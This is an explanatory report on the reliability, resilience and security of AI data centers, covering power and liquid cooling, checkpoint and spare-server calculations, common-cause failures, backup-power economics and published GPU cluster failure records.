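# Making AI Computing Hardware and Data Centers Secure, Reliable and Resilient

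## What an AI data center is made of and what can fail

An AI data center is a building, or a group of neighboring buildings, full of computers that train AI models and run them for users. Most of the computation runs on accelerators, which are processors built for AI arithmetic, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) that NVIDIA sells or the Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) that Google designs for itself. A large training run uses tens of thousands of accelerators for weeks. The accelerators need uninterrupted electricity, nearly all of which turns into heat that pumps and fans must remove from the building.

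The biggest change in data centers has been the heat they produce. *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2*, an industry primer on cooling (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues, 2025), reports that a rack, the cabinet that holds the servers, drew at most 5 to 10 kilowatts in the 2010s. In March 2024 NVIDIA announced a rack that draws 120 kilowatts. *Integrated Design Principles*, guidance from ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, puts the limit of air cooling at about 40 kilowatts per rack. New AI racks therefore use liquid cooling, so a pump failure can now disrupt computing.

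### From the accelerator to the cluster

NVIDIA's current rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, shows how the pieces fit together. *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that four cloud providers already had it running in July. In NVIDIA's design, two GPUs and one general-purpose processor share a board. Two boards slide into the rack together as a compute tray, which does the job of a server, and eighteen trays hold the rack's 72 GPUs. A network inside the rack, NVLink, connects the GPUs closely enough that software can treat the rack as one large accelerator. By NVIDIA's specifications, each GPU can exchange about 3 terabytes per second over NVLink, but only 0.45 over the links that leave the rack. A 100-megawatt site holds about 40,000 of these GPUs, which works out to 2.5 kilowatts of site power per GPU.

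Many racks on a shared fast network make a cluster. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a cluster that Meta built across several buildings. One layer of switches joins the GPUs in a rack, a second joins racks into a zone, and a third joins the zones and the buildings. The delay between two GPUs in different racks of the same zone is 7 times as long as between two in the same rack. It is 15 times as long between zones and 30 times as long between buildings.

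The last part of the cluster is storage, which feeds training data to the accelerators and holds checkpoints, saved copies of a training run that engineers can use to restart it.

### Why one failure stops a training run

A large model does not fit in one accelerator's memory, so a group of accelerators holds one copy between them, and the job runs many such groups side by side. The usual scheme, which *SPARe* (2026), a proposal for fault-tolerant training, sets out, is synchronous data parallelism. One step goes as follows:

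1. Each group takes its own share of the training data and computes a gradient, a long list of small corrections that would improve the model on that data.
2. Accelerators that hold the same piece of the model in different groups send one another their gradients and add them up.
3. Every accelerator applies the total to its piece, so that all the copies stay identical, and the next step begins.

On Meta's cluster, a step takes about 20 seconds. *SHIFT* (2025), a study of network faults, explains that one dead GPU, network card or cable stalls the whole job because the sum in the middle of each step needs a contribution from every group. A slow GPU delays all the others. Operators cannot simply continue without the dead machine, because the usual communication software locks its list of members when the job starts. They have to stop the job, bring in a spare, reconnect everything and reload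 the last checkpoint, losing whatever the job computed since that checkpoint.

Bigger clusters fail more often and take longer to restart. Meta's communication software needed 17 seconds to connect 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds to connect 98,000. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes and take up to 10 minutes to recover, leaving as little as 8 minutes of training in every 18, or 44 percent. An earlier job on 32,000 GPUs spent 95 to 97 percent of its time training. Their method lets healthy groups of GPUs keep training while the failed group restarts and catches up, which raised the share to 80 percent. It also makes the amount of data per training step vary. The team found no significant harm to the finished model, but extrapolated this from runs on 256 GPUs.

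Most failures are in the computing hardware. Meta logged 678 interruptions to the 32,000-GPU job. Faults in the memory packaged with the GPU caused 155 of them, and the cooling system caused two. Counting every interruption equally understates the importance of cooling, because a cooling fault can disable every rack on the same pipes, while a memory fault disables one GPU.

### Why serving fails more gradually

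Failures are less disruptive when running a finished model for users, which engineers call serving or inference. The operator spreads requests among many replicas, each a complete copy of the model on a handful of accelerators. The accelerators within a replica depend on one another, so one failed process halts the whole replica. A crashed machine stops everything running on it at once, as *LUMEN* (2026), a design for faster recovery, describes. The remaining replicas then handle the traffic. Users wait longer, but the service drops requests only if it was already close to its limit.

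An NVIDIA cluster of 918 GPUs running about 150 replicas had 5,762 replica restarts over 18 weeks, or 46 a day, with a median recovery time of 3.5 minutes (Saereesitthipitak, Feigin and colleagues, 2026, *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo*). In at least 77 percent of the restarts, the GPUs were apparently fine and only the software had failed. The cluster lost 2,967 GPU-hours to the restarts, about one in every thousand if all the GPUs were in service throughout. This figure excludes the spare GPUs that operators pay for all year to cover such gaps.

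By a crude estimate, if those 918 GPUs had been running one synchronous job, 46 stops a day of 3.5 minutes each would have left all of them idle 11 percent of the time.

### The path of the electricity

Power arrives from the grid at thousands of volts and reaches the processor at about one volt. *EasyRider* (2026), a study of power swings in training, gives an example in which it arrives at 13.8 kilovolts. *Toward Next-Generation AI Data Centers* (Lee, Wojda and colleagues, 2026), a review from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, describes the stages in between. A transformer lowers the voltage to 480 volts of alternating current in the United States, or 400 in Europe and Asia. The current then passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), whose batteries provide power after a grid failure until the backup generators start. Distribution units and long conductor bars carry it to the racks.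 In each rack, a shelf of power supplies converts it to direct current at 48 volts, and converters beside the chips lower the voltage a final time.

The largest operators and equipment makers are moving from the 48-volt stage to about 800 volts to reduce the current. At 48 volts, a rack drawing one megawatt would need about 20,000 amperes, more than any practical conductor inside a cabinet can comfortably carry. At 800 volts, the same rack needs 1,250 amperes. Lee and colleagues also expect compact electronic converters to replace the big grid transformer eventually, but do not yet consider them reliable enough to replace it completely.

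A UPS stores energy to cover outages on the grid side. Thousands of accelerators that start and stop computing in unison also cause swings in the data center's power demand that last seconds, and *EasyRider* points out that conventional UPS systems are not built to smooth them.

### The path of the heat

A server that draws one kilowatt of electricity gives off about one kilowatt of heat. In a liquid-cooled rack, the heat first enters a cold plate, a metal block that sits on the chip and has coolant running through it. The coolant then flows out of the rack to a coolant distribution unit (CDU), which contains pumps, control electronics and a heat exchanger. The heat exchanger transfers heat from the coolant to the building's water without mixing the two liquids. According to Sty's *Designing for AI Workloads*, the CDU also keeps the coolant's flow, pressure and temperature within the limits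 set by the server's maker. The coolant must also stay above the dew point, or water will condense on the pipes.

The building's water then carries the heat to equipment that releases it outdoors:

- A chiller is a large refrigerator. It compresses a refrigerant until it is hot enough to give up its heat to outside air or to a second water loop.
- A cooling tower sprays that second loop's water over a porous filling, where some of it evaporates and cools the rest. It uses a lot of water.
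- A dry cooler is a radiator with fans. It consumes no water, but it cannot cool the liquid below the temperature of the air.

The current NVIDIA racks accept water as warm as 45 °C, so in most climates dry coolers can cool it cheaply nearly all year without a chiller. According to ASHRAE, the coolers lose efficiency above roughly 35 to 40 °C outdoors, and operators may have to spray them with mist. If that is not enough, the chips throttle, slowing down to avoid overheating.

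The newest racks can also no longer fall back on fans if liquid cooling fails. Tom's Hardware's *Behind the scenes at Nvidia's engineering superlab* reports that fans removed part of the heat in the previous generation, but the Vera Rubin trays rely on liquid alone.

### Why power and cooling depend on each other

Pumps, fans, chillers and their controllers all need electricity. CIGRE USNC (2025), the US committee of an international association of power engineers, estimates that cooling uses 5 to 30 percent of a data center's electricity. Backing up all the cooling equipment with batteries is expensive, and some sites have not done so. ACHR News' *The heat is on but the CRACs are off* models a power outage at such a site. The servers keep running on the UPS and producing heat, while the chillers wait for the generators and then have to restart.

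How long servers can run after cooling stops depends on whether they are cooled by air or liquid. ASHRAE cites 5 to 10 minutes for air-cooled servers and about 30 seconds before liquid-cooled ones throttle, based on tests of older, less powerful machines. Vertiv's *Why your liquid cooling investment needs dedicated power protection* warns of less than a second for a high-power chip, but Vertiv sells backup power and so has a commercial interest in a short estimate.

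Power delivery also depends on cooling, since the conductors that bring very large currents into a rack now need cooling of their own. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) concludes that engineers must assess the reliability of the whole coupled system, including the grid, because a site can be unreliable even when each server and UPS has good reliability figures. Uptime Institute's *Resiliency considerations with DLC* (2023) found that liquid cooling also forced building engineers and computer staff, who used to work separately, to collaborate closely when there was no recognized standard for making liquid cooling resilient.

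### Reliability, availability, resilience and security

Engineers distinguish between reliability, availability, resilience and security, though the words overlap in everyday speech. Reliability is the probability that equipment works without failure for a stated time. A common measure is the mean time between failures (MTBF), the average working time between one failure and the next. Availability is the share of time a system is usable. Resilience is the ability to keep working through a disturbance or to recover quickly after it. Security is protection against deliberate theft, alteration or disruption.

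Reliability, availability, resilience and security are different properties, and a cluster can have some without the others. A cluster that fails once an hour and is back five seconds later is unreliable, but it is resilient to those failures and available 99.86 percent of the time. Another cluster runs for a year without a fault until a flood closes it for a month. Its reliability was excellent, but its availability over the thirteen months is about 92 percent. A third has perfect uptime but is not secure, because an intruder has secretly altered the model it serves.

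How much of a data center's time is usable depends on the work it is doing. Five seconds of downtime an hour would hardly affect a chat service, but a training run that had to return to a half-hour-old checkpoint after each interruption would lose half its work.

### Redundancy and its limits

Redundancy means having more equipment than the load requires. If a hall needs four CDUs, N is four. Adding one spare makes N+1, or five CDUs, and adding a complete second set makes 2N, or eight. Sty describes N+1 as typical for CDUs, with the pipes laid in loops so that water can reach a rack from either side.

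A fault's failure domain is everything that the fault disrupts. A broken compute tray stops four GPUs. A typical coolant distribution unit (CDU) can handle a little over one megawatt, enough for about eight 120-kilowatt racks, so losing one without a spare stops 576 GPUs. Software can widen or narrow the failure domain. In synchronous training, any fault affects the whole job, but Meta reduced this effect by letting groups of GPUs fail separately. ASHRAE recommends dividing the plumbing in a large hall into zones with leak sensors and automatic shut-off valves, which limits how much equipment a leak affects.

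Spares help only if they do not fail along with the thing they replace. A common-cause failure is one in which a single event disables several units that should back each other up. Five CDUs on one electrical circuit all stop if that circuit fails, and a heat wave weakens every dry cooler on the roof. Shared software can also cause such failures. Meta traced a growing number of storage-drive failures to one fatal bug in the drives' firmware, the built-in software that runs a device. A backup drive with the same firmware has the same bug. An attacker can also look for whatever the main unit and its spare have in common.

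### The four zones of NIST's reference design

To analyze the security of the computers themselves, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, divides the computing environment into four zones.

- The computing zone holds the accelerators and their fast networks.
- The data storage zone holds training data, checkpoints and finished models.
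- The access zone is where users, administrators and outside data come in. It includes the gateway that checks requests to a model and routes them to a server.
- The management zone contains the machines from which administrators configure, schedule and monitor everything else.

Guo and Tomlinson's map covers only the server room. They leave the building, the supply chain, the staff and the operational technology (the controllers that run power and cooling) to a separate effort, although they list attacks on power and cooling as ways to deny service.

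### What different kinds of evidence can show

Operators can calculate how many spares to buy or how often to save a checkpoint, if the assumed failure rates hold and the failures are independent. Those rates come from records of working clusters, which few companies publish. The records can miss a chip that computes wrong answers without reporting an error, because it is logged only if someone notices the damage. Salpekar and colleagues list 37 interruptions from invalid or silently corrupted numbers, which Meta's engineers traced to seven machines, some of them after evaluations of the model gave odd results. Engineers can also run tests designed to find such chips. In a laboratory, they can stop a pump on purpose and time what follows, usually on one rack. Surveys and outage reports cover whole sites, but in less detail and only as far as operators choose to disclose. Electrical measurements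 capture swings too quick for any survey. War damage is the only direct evidence of what happens when an attack disables entire buildings, and there are few cases. A security researcher who breaks into a processor or a pump controller proves that the attack works on that device, but this is little evidence of how often anyone tries it. For attacks that nobody has yet seen, expert judgment is the only source.

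## Calculating redundancy, spare machines and checkpoints

Before a cluster has its own failure record, its operator has to decide how often to save a training run, how many spare machines to keep and how much backup equipment to buy. A few short formulas give initial estimates from a failure rate. Most assume that failures are independent, meaning that one does not make another more likely.

### Why large jobs fail often

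A synchronous training job stops when any part it depends on fails, so the failure rates of the parts add up. A network link with an MTBF of five years fails 0.2 times a year on average. A cluster with 100,000 such links therefore has 20,000 link failures a year. In general:

MTBF of the job = MTBF of one part ÷ number of parts

*100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) estimates how often network links fail in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. If each link lasts an average of five years, or 2,628,000 minutes, some link in the cluster fails about every 26 minutes. *MCCL* (Ferrero, Castellano and colleagues, 2026) still cites this estimate. Patel and Nishball also considered network hardware that merges pairs of links. Even assuming that a merged link would last only four years, halving the number of links increased the time between failures to 42 minutes.

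A large cluster can have frequent failures even when each part is very reliable. According to Converge Digest, Google's Ryohei Urata described a cluster with about a million optical links, each with a 0.004 percent chance of failing on a given day. Each link lasts 68 years on average, but the cluster has about 40 link failures a day, or one every 36 minutes.

*SPARe* applies the same division to all kinds of interruptions. Meta's Llama 3 training run failed about once every three hours on 16,000 GPUs. At the same rate per GPU, a run would fail every 30 minutes on 96,000 GPUs and every five minutes on 600,000.

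The division leaves out parts that slow down without failing, even though they can delay the whole job. Ferrero and colleagues cite measurements in which slowdowns from network congestion lasted 72 minutes on average.

### How often to save a checkpoint

The Young–Daly rule, which Young published in 1974 and Daly refined in 2006, gives the interval between checkpoints that wastes the least time. Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues, in *A survey on checkpointing strategies*, derive it as follows:

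1. The job pauses for one save per interval. This costs a share of its time equal to save time ÷ interval.
2. A failure strikes, on average, halfway between two checkpoints and destroys half an interval of work. This happens once per MTBF, so it costs interval ÷ (2 × MTBF).
3. A longer interval reduces the cost of saving but increases the cost of repeating work. The total is smallest when the two costs are equal, which gives interval = √(2 × save time × MTBF).
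4. At that interval, the total share of time lost is √(2 × save time ÷ MTBF).

With a failure every 26 minutes and saves that take 30 seconds, the best interval between saves is 308 seconds. The job then loses about 20 percent of its time, half to saving and half to repeating work. With 3-second saves, the best interval is 97 seconds and the loss is about 6 percent. The loss is proportional to the square root of the save time, so making saves ten times as fast reduces it only about threefold.

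Restarting after failures also takes time, which adds restart time ÷ MTBF to the fraction of time lost, whatever the checkpoint interval. In this example, a five-minute restart adds about 19 percentage points, so an operator whose saves are already fast gains more from speeding up restarts than from speeding up saves further.

Many systems keep computing while they save a checkpoint. If a job runs at 90 percent of its normal speed during a 30-second save, the job loses only 3 seconds of work, and the formula uses 3 seconds instead of 30.

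Some AI developers use the rule. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the report on the trillion-parameter language model Ling-1T, derives it independently and reports that the interval chosen for that model was 48 minutes. That interval would be ideal for a job that fails once a day and takes 48 seconds to save.

Missing the best checkpoint interval wastes little time. Saving and repeated work together take 25 percent more time than the minimum at half or double the best interval, and 67 percent more at three times the best interval. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a 504-GPU training run with an MTBF of 56.2 hours, in which the interval was about three times the optimum for much of the run. Repeated work took 2 to 3 percent of the time. By the formula, the best interval would have reduced the lost time by only about one percentage point.

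*Resiliency Requirements for AI training Deployments* (O'Neil, 2025) reports on a roundtable where managers from ten organizations saw no framework for optimizing checkpoint frequency. The Young–Daly rule for setting the interval between checkpoints was about fifty years old by then, but it is hard to apply without knowing the mean time between failures (MTBF). Bautista-Gomez and colleagues suggest finding the MTBF by trial and error. The operator starts with a guess, halves it if the job fails before the first checkpoint, and doubles it after several intervals without a failure.

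### When the rule breaks down

The derivation assumes that the interval, the save and the restart are each short compared with the MTBF. *Fault tolerance (2)*, a set of lecture slides by Benoit, limits each to 27 percent of the MTBF. An interval within that limit has at most a 3 percent chance of containing two or more failures. For a 26-minute MTBF, the limit is about seven minutes, so a 308-second interval and a five-minute restart are both acceptable.

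Even within the limit, adding the separate losses overestimates the total. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues also give an exact formula for failures that occur at a constant rate, and the table compares its result with the sum for the 26-minute example.

| | 30-second saves | 3-second saves |
|---|---|---|
| Best interval | 308 seconds | 97 seconds |
| Loss from saving and repeated work | 20% | 6% |
| Loss from five-minute restarts | 19% | 19% |
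| Simple sum | 39% | 25% |
| Exact loss | 32% | 22% |

The simple sum is too high mainly because it counts a full restart and half an interval of lost work for every failure. A failure during a restart wastes only the part already completed.

The rule is useless at a much larger scale. *SPARe* describes a possible cluster of over 600,000 GPUs that fails every five minutes and needs more than an hour to restart. If each failure forces the restart to begin again, the chance of completing a one-hour restart is about 1 in 160,000. No checkpoint interval can help such a job, so it has to survive most failures without restarting. *SPARe* proposes assigning each share of the training data to several groups of GPUs, so that a surviving group can do a failed group's work. This requires two to three times as much computation.

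Real hardware does not fail at a constant rate. When failures are more frequent early on, as they often are, the best checkpoint interval starts short and grows. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues consider a fixed interval good enough in many such cases. Silent data corruption is a worse problem, because a checkpoint saved after the error also contains the error.

### Availability in series and in parallel

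The availability of a single part depends on how often it fails and how long the repair takes:

availability = MTBF ÷ (MTBF + repair time)

A pump that runs for 990 hours between failures and takes 10 hours to repair is available 99 percent of the time. A pump that runs for 99 hours and takes one hour to repair has the same availability, but it would interrupt a training job ten times as often.

Parts are in series if the system needs all of them, and their availabilities multiply. A transformer, a UPS and a distribution unit that are each available 99.9 percent of the time form a power path that is available 99.7 percent of the time. With thousands of parts, the product becomes very small. If each of 4,096 servers is available 99.9 percent of the time, all of them work at once only 1.7 percent of the time. With ten spares, at least 4,096 servers work 99.6 percent of the time.

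Parts are in parallel if any one of them is enough to keep the system running. If their failures are independent, their unavailabilities multiply. Two chillers that are each unavailable 1 percent of the time are then both down 0.01 percent of the time, or about 53 minutes a year.

The same reasoning applies to N+1 and 2N. Suppose a hall needs four CDUs and each is unavailable 1 percent of the time. With no spare, the hall is short of cooling for 345 hours a year. With one spare (N+1), this falls to 8.6 hours. With eight CDUs (2N), the calculation gives 0.2 seconds, which is not believable for any real plant.

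### Adding common-cause failures

The 0.2 seconds would be correct only if nothing could ever disable several CDUs together. The simplest correction is the beta-factor model. NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook from the US nuclear regulator, describes it as useful when data on common causes are scarce. The model splits the unavailability of each unit, Q, into an independent part and a part, β × Q, that comes from events that disable the whole group. For two units:

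both down = ((1 − β) × Q)² + β × Q

If each of two chillers is unavailable 1 percent of the time and 5 percent of failures affect both, independent failures leave both down 0.009 percent of the time and shared failures 0.05 percent. Together that is about 0.06 percent of the time, or five hours a year, compared with 53 minutes if all failures were independent.

For the CDUs, the same 5 percent raises the yearly shortage from 8.6 to 12 hours with one spare, and from 0.2 seconds to 4.4 hours with a full second set. Buying more CDUs of the same kind cannot reduce the 4.4 hours, so the operator has to remove the shared causes.

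The NRC handbook lists four things that make units fail together: shared working conditions, environment, design or manufacturer, and maintenance. Buying different equipment helps only if the parts that fail are also different. The Sequoyah nuclear plant had some feedwater pumps driven by electric motors and others by steam turbines, but in 1998 the packing, the seal around the shaft, failed in both kinds.

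Separating the equipment seems to help more. Of 341 common-cause events at US nuclear plants from 1989 to 2021, only about 10 percent involved similar equipment in more than one reactor unit. Until better estimates exist, the NRC tells its analysts to multiply the usual common-cause figures by 0.1 when the equipment belongs to different units. Applying that ratio to data centers is only a guess, but if it held for chillers in separate buildings, the two chillers would both be down 0.015 percent of the time instead of 0.06 percent.

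### Simulating a pool of spare servers

Formulas become unwieldy when servers fail, are sent for repair and return, sometimes with the same defect. *AIReSim* (Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin, 2026) instead simulates these events one at a time.

One example is a job that needs 4,096 servers. It starts with 16 extra servers, called warm standbys, that can quickly replace failed ones. A working pool holds more idle servers. When those run out, the job has to wait 20 minutes to get servers from a spare pool of 200, which run other jobs until they are needed. If the spare pool is empty too, the job stalls until a server returns from repair.

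The simulation rests on several assumptions:

- 15 percent of the servers have a hidden defect that makes them fail more often, and nobody knows which ones they are.
- Each server fails at a constant rate, and only while it runs the job.
- Automated repair takes two hours on average. Some servers then need manual repair, which takes two days.
- 40 percent of automated repairs and 20 percent of manual repairs leave the defect in place.
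- Repairs are independent of one another, and the cluster runs only one AI job.

The team varied the size of the working pool together with one other setting at a time. Only two of those other settings had much effect on training time: the time to recover from a failure and, less strongly, the wait for a server from the spare pool. The team concluded that 32 extra servers were enough, but gave the resulting pool size as 4,160, which is 64 more than the job needs.

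A rough check supports the finding that a small pool is enough. The default settings imply that a job running without pause would at first fail about 72 times a day, or once every 20 minutes. Each recovery also takes 20 minutes, so the job would run only half the time and fail about 36 times a day. An average repair takes about half a day, so fewer than 20 servers would be out for repair at once.

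The finding that failure rates hardly matter is more doubtful. The share of time lost to restarts is recovery time ÷ MTBF, so doubling the failure rate should slow the job about as much as doubling the recovery time, and the team varied one of the failure rates tenfold. The default failure rates per server are also about four times those in the Llama 3 run, although the paper calls them consistent with that run. Pattabiraman and colleagues describe the settings as hypothetical and warn that the results may not hold for other clusters. They checked the simulator against Meta's internal failure data.

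### Whether training sites need backup power

Conventional data centers have batteries, generators and duplicate power lines so that users never notice a grid failure. Uptime Institute (2025) pointed out that users are unlikely to notice when a training run stops. The run can also restart from a checkpoint, so there is disagreement about whether training sites need the same costly equipment.

Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a site near Atlanta whose GPUs run without on-site generators, UPS systems or dual power feeds. Microsoft chose the location for its reliable grid. The company says the site can achieve 99.99 percent availability for what 99.9 percent would cost.

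In *Resiliency will be re-examined, but few will compromise*, Lawrence (2026) expects most builders to keep full redundancy. He argues that computing equipment costs so much more than backup power that any outage is expensive. His example is Applied Digital, which lost over $60 million in production in early 2024 after prolonged outages in its cryptocurrency-mining business. He also expects that most sites will need to run a mixture of work. Lawrence writes for Uptime Institute, which sells certification of resilient designs.

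The managers at O'Neil's roundtable said that some sites have to shut down equipment to service their power and cooling, and could lose weeks of work that way. Uptime's Tier III grade is for sites that can service any part without shutting down. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reports that some large training sites copied low-redundancy designs from cryptocurrency mining, but that more recent evidence suggests a trend toward Tier III.

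We can use the availability formulas to calculate what each position costs. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* estimates that the site cost $24.1 billion. Spread over an assumed life of five years, this is about $550,000 an hour.

| Availability of the power supply | Downtime per year | Cost of idle equipment per year |
|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 53 minutes | $0.5 million |
| 99.9% | 8.8 hours | $4.8 million |
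| 99% | 88 hours | $48 million |

Lawrence estimates that full backup power for a campus of over 100 megawatts often costs tens of millions of dollars to install. If the grid is up 99.99 percent of the time, backup power would save only about $2.4 million over five years. At 99.9 percent it would save $24 million and might roughly break even, and at 99 percent it would pay for itself quickly. Microsoft's decision to go without generators therefore makes sense if its figure for the grid's reliability is right.

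Component failures also cost a training site far more than power outages do when power is available 99.9 percent of the time. In the 26-minute example, cutting the time needed to save a checkpoint from 30 seconds to 3 recovered 10 percent of the cluster's time. That would be worth almost $500 million a year at the Atlanta site.

The case for giving up batteries is weaker, because an availability figure does not show the number of interruptions. The 53 minutes a year could be one outage or about fifty dips of a minute each. If the site needs an hour to restart after every dip, fifty dips would cause 50 hours of downtime a year, at a cost of about $28 million. Batteries that last a few minutes would prevent this. Microsoft mentions on-site energy storage for smoothing power swings, which might bridge some of the dips.

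Maintenance is the best reason for redundancy. Shutting down the whole Atlanta site for two weeks would cost about $185 million, so duplicate power lines and pipes could be cheap by comparison. Servicing one section at a time would cost less, but a synchronous job would then have to run on fewer GPUs.

A site failure could destroy the model, as the roundtable also warned, but only if the checkpoints were lost too. Keeping a copy at another site prevents that. Lawrence's point about mixed work is stronger, because Microsoft designed the site to handle a range of workloads.

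On these numbers, a training site with an excellent grid connection can reasonably do without generators. Giving up short-term batteries, or the ability to service equipment while the site is running, is harder to justify.

### When failure rates are guesses or failures are linked

An error in the estimated failure rate causes a smaller error in the checkpoint interval. If the true MTBF is four times the estimate, the interval is wrong only by a factor of two.

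The decision about backup power is much more sensitive to the outage rate. Lawrence cites a warning from the US Department of Energy that grid outages could increase a hundredfold by 2030. In Atlanta, that would raise downtime from 53 minutes to 88 hours a year, and generators that are a waste of money at the current rate would pay for themselves within a few years at most. The formula does not predict which outage rate Microsoft will face.

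Calculated downtime is just as sensitive to the assumed share of common-cause failures. If 1 percent of chiller failures hit both units, both are down 0.02 percent of the time, but if 10 percent do, both are down 0.11 percent of the time. The nuclear industry can estimate such shares from decades of failure reports in a shared database. Uptime's most accurate data on site failures come from a database that operators contribute to under non-disclosure agreements, so outsiders cannot easily check their estimates. Analysts can also include only the shared causes they think of, and a shared firmware bug may be unknown until it causes a failure.

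Linked failures affect checkpoints and spares differently. If a CDU without a backup fails and stops eight racks, the training job is interrupted once and restarts from one checkpoint. But it loses 144 compute trays at once, more than twice the 64 extra servers in the AIReSim example.

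## What failure records from GPU clusters show about detection and recovery

Operators need a failure rate to calculate how often to save checkpoints and how many spare machines to keep, and they get one by logging what breaks on working clusters. Four studies give enough detail to compare. The failure rates they report differ almost twentyfold, partly because each team counted different things.

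### Four sets of records

Meta's research clusters are the usual baseline. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) covers eleven months of work on two clusters with a total of about 24,000 NVIDIA A100 GPUs, or over 150 million GPU-hours. Jobs on 1,024 GPUs failed about every 7.9 hours. The team projected that a job on 131,072 GPUs would fail every 0.23 hours, or about 14 minutes.

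The Chinese technology company ByteDance has published the largest count of incidents. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports about 55,000 in three months, across 778,135 training jobs. Engineers deliberately stopping a job to change the code or data accounted for 17 percent of them, and the rest were crashes, hangs and slowdowns. The paper also describes two jobs that each ran on 9,600 GPUs. Excluding deliberate stops, one had 155 failures in three months and the other had 94 in one month.

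*From Detection to Recovery* covers a much smaller cluster of 504 NVIDIA B200 GPUs, in 63 servers with eight GPUs each. The cluster had 17 failure events in 55 days, five of which were faults in the NVLink connections between GPUs.

The fourth cluster used accelerators so new that many of their faults had no documented error code. *SIGMA* (2025), a report from Microsoft Research, covers 1,688 to 2,144 of these accelerators from March to early August 2025. At first, the cluster had 5.52 disruptions a day with just over 1,600 accelerators in service. The median time to failure for jobs on more than 1,440 accelerators was as low as 2.67 hours.

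Dividing each count by the number of accelerators and days puts the studies on one scale.

| Cluster or job | What the team counted | Events per 1,000 accelerators per day |
|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues, three-month job | Failures, without deliberate stops | 0.18 |
| Wan and colleagues, one-month job | Failures, without deliberate stops | 0.33 |
| *From Detection to Recovery* | Failure events | 0.61 |
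| Kokolis and colleagues, projection for 131,072 GPUs | Job failures | 0.80 |
| Kokolis and colleagues, jobs on 1,024 GPUs | Job failures | 3.0 |
| *SIGMA*, first weeks | System disruptions | 3.4 |

Meta's Llama 3 run of 2024, for years the standard reference, had a failure rate of 0.47. A job on 100,000 accelerators would fail every 80 minutes at the lowest rate in the table and every four minutes at the highest.

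None of these figures comes from racks that join 72 GPUs. The 504-GPU cluster used B200s, which belong to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, the one before Vera Rubin, but they were in separate servers. NVIDIA engineers gave a talk in June 2026 about running a large cluster of Blackwell racks. The abstract, in @Scale's *Systems & Reliability 2026* (2026), lists health checks, rack testing and slow nodes among the topics but gives no failure rates.

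### Why the rates disagree

Even on one cluster, the failure rate can change considerably with the definition of a failure. On the 504 GPUs, counting only the ten failures with an NVIDIA error code that identified the server and the time gives 0.36 failures per 1,000 GPUs per day. Counting the 23 training runs that ended abnormally gives 0.83. Meta's two figures are also inconsistent. If 1,024 GPUs have a failure every 7.9 hours, then at the same rate per GPU, 131,072 should have one about every four minutes, not every 14. The two figures are probably based on different kinds of failure or different samples of jobs.

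The recorded causes also depend on how a failure is defined. In ByteDance's three-month log, 36 percent of incidents were CUDA errors, a broad category for failed GPU programs. Another 26 percent were servers running short of processor capacity, memory or disk space. Only 0.3 percent were labeled as GPU memory errors. But *From Detection to Recovery* reproduces figures from Minder, another ByteDance system, in which GPU memory errors caused 38.9 percent of failures. Minder is designed to detect faulty machines, whereas Wan and colleagues counted everything that interrupted any job. Their log may also record a bad memory chip as a CUDA error.

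A failure's symptom often does not reveal its cause. In one month of ByteDance's large jobs, 62 failures were illegal memory accesses, in which a program tries to use memory it has no right to. Engineers traced 41 of them to mistakes in the users' code and 21 to the infrastructure. The infrastructure was at fault in 21 of 26 hangs.

Failure rates also vary with the age and generation of the hardware. The Microsoft cluster's high rate is from its first weeks, when both the accelerators and their software were new. ByteDance's two big jobs had more failures late in their runs, which the team attributed partly to wear from prolonged training and partly to new code. Cui and colleagues (2025) found 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU on the H100 as on the older A100, possibly because the H100 has more memory.

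Operators also lower the recorded failure rate by removing suspect machines before they fail. On the 504-GPU cluster, they kept some servers out of the main training job by giving them small, separate jobs. Three of the 63 servers accounted for over half of all exclusions. Microsoft tested every server before assigning it to a job, so a bad one would count as a failed test rather than a failed job.

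Finally, operators choose what to publish. The ByteDance, Microsoft and 504-GPU studies all come from teams that built the recovery software they describe. ByteDance reports that its two big jobs spent up to 97 percent of their time training, but says less about its other jobs. Microsoft published its bad first weeks, but to show how much the cluster later improved. An operator whose cluster never improved has little reason to publish anything. The rates near the bottom of the table are therefore safer for planning a new cluster, at least for its first few months.

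### How a failed job recovers

Recovery follows much the same sequence on all of these clusters:

1. Health checks or error codes reveal that something is wrong.
2. Software or an engineer works out which machine is at fault.
3. The scheduler, the program that assigns machines to jobs, quarantines the faulty one so that no job can use it.
4. A standby machine takes its place.
5. The job reloads the last saved state of the model.
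6. Training resumes while technicians test or repair the quarantined machine.

At ByteDance, detecting an obvious failure takes about a minute, and finding the faulty machine takes 2 to 15 minutes. Restarting a job on about 10,000 GPUs then often takes more than ten minutes.

### Health checks and error codes

ByteDance's recovery system, ByteRobust, can detect an operating-system fault in 2 seconds, a lost or overheated GPU in 10 and a broken network card in 30. Its checks put no load on the GPUs. Without these checks, a job can hang until its communication software times out, which takes 10 minutes to an hour depending on the settings.

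NVIDIA's GPU driver reports faults as numbered XID codes. The code tells the operator how drastic the response has to be, as in these examples from *From Detection to Recovery*:

| XID code | Fault | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 79 | The server has lost contact with the GPU | Restart the server |
| 119 | The GPU's own control processor has stopped answering | Reset the GPU |
| 145, 149 | NVLink fault | Reset the GPU |
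| 94 | Memory error that the GPU has contained | Restart the program |
| 31 | Program used an invalid memory address | Restart the program |

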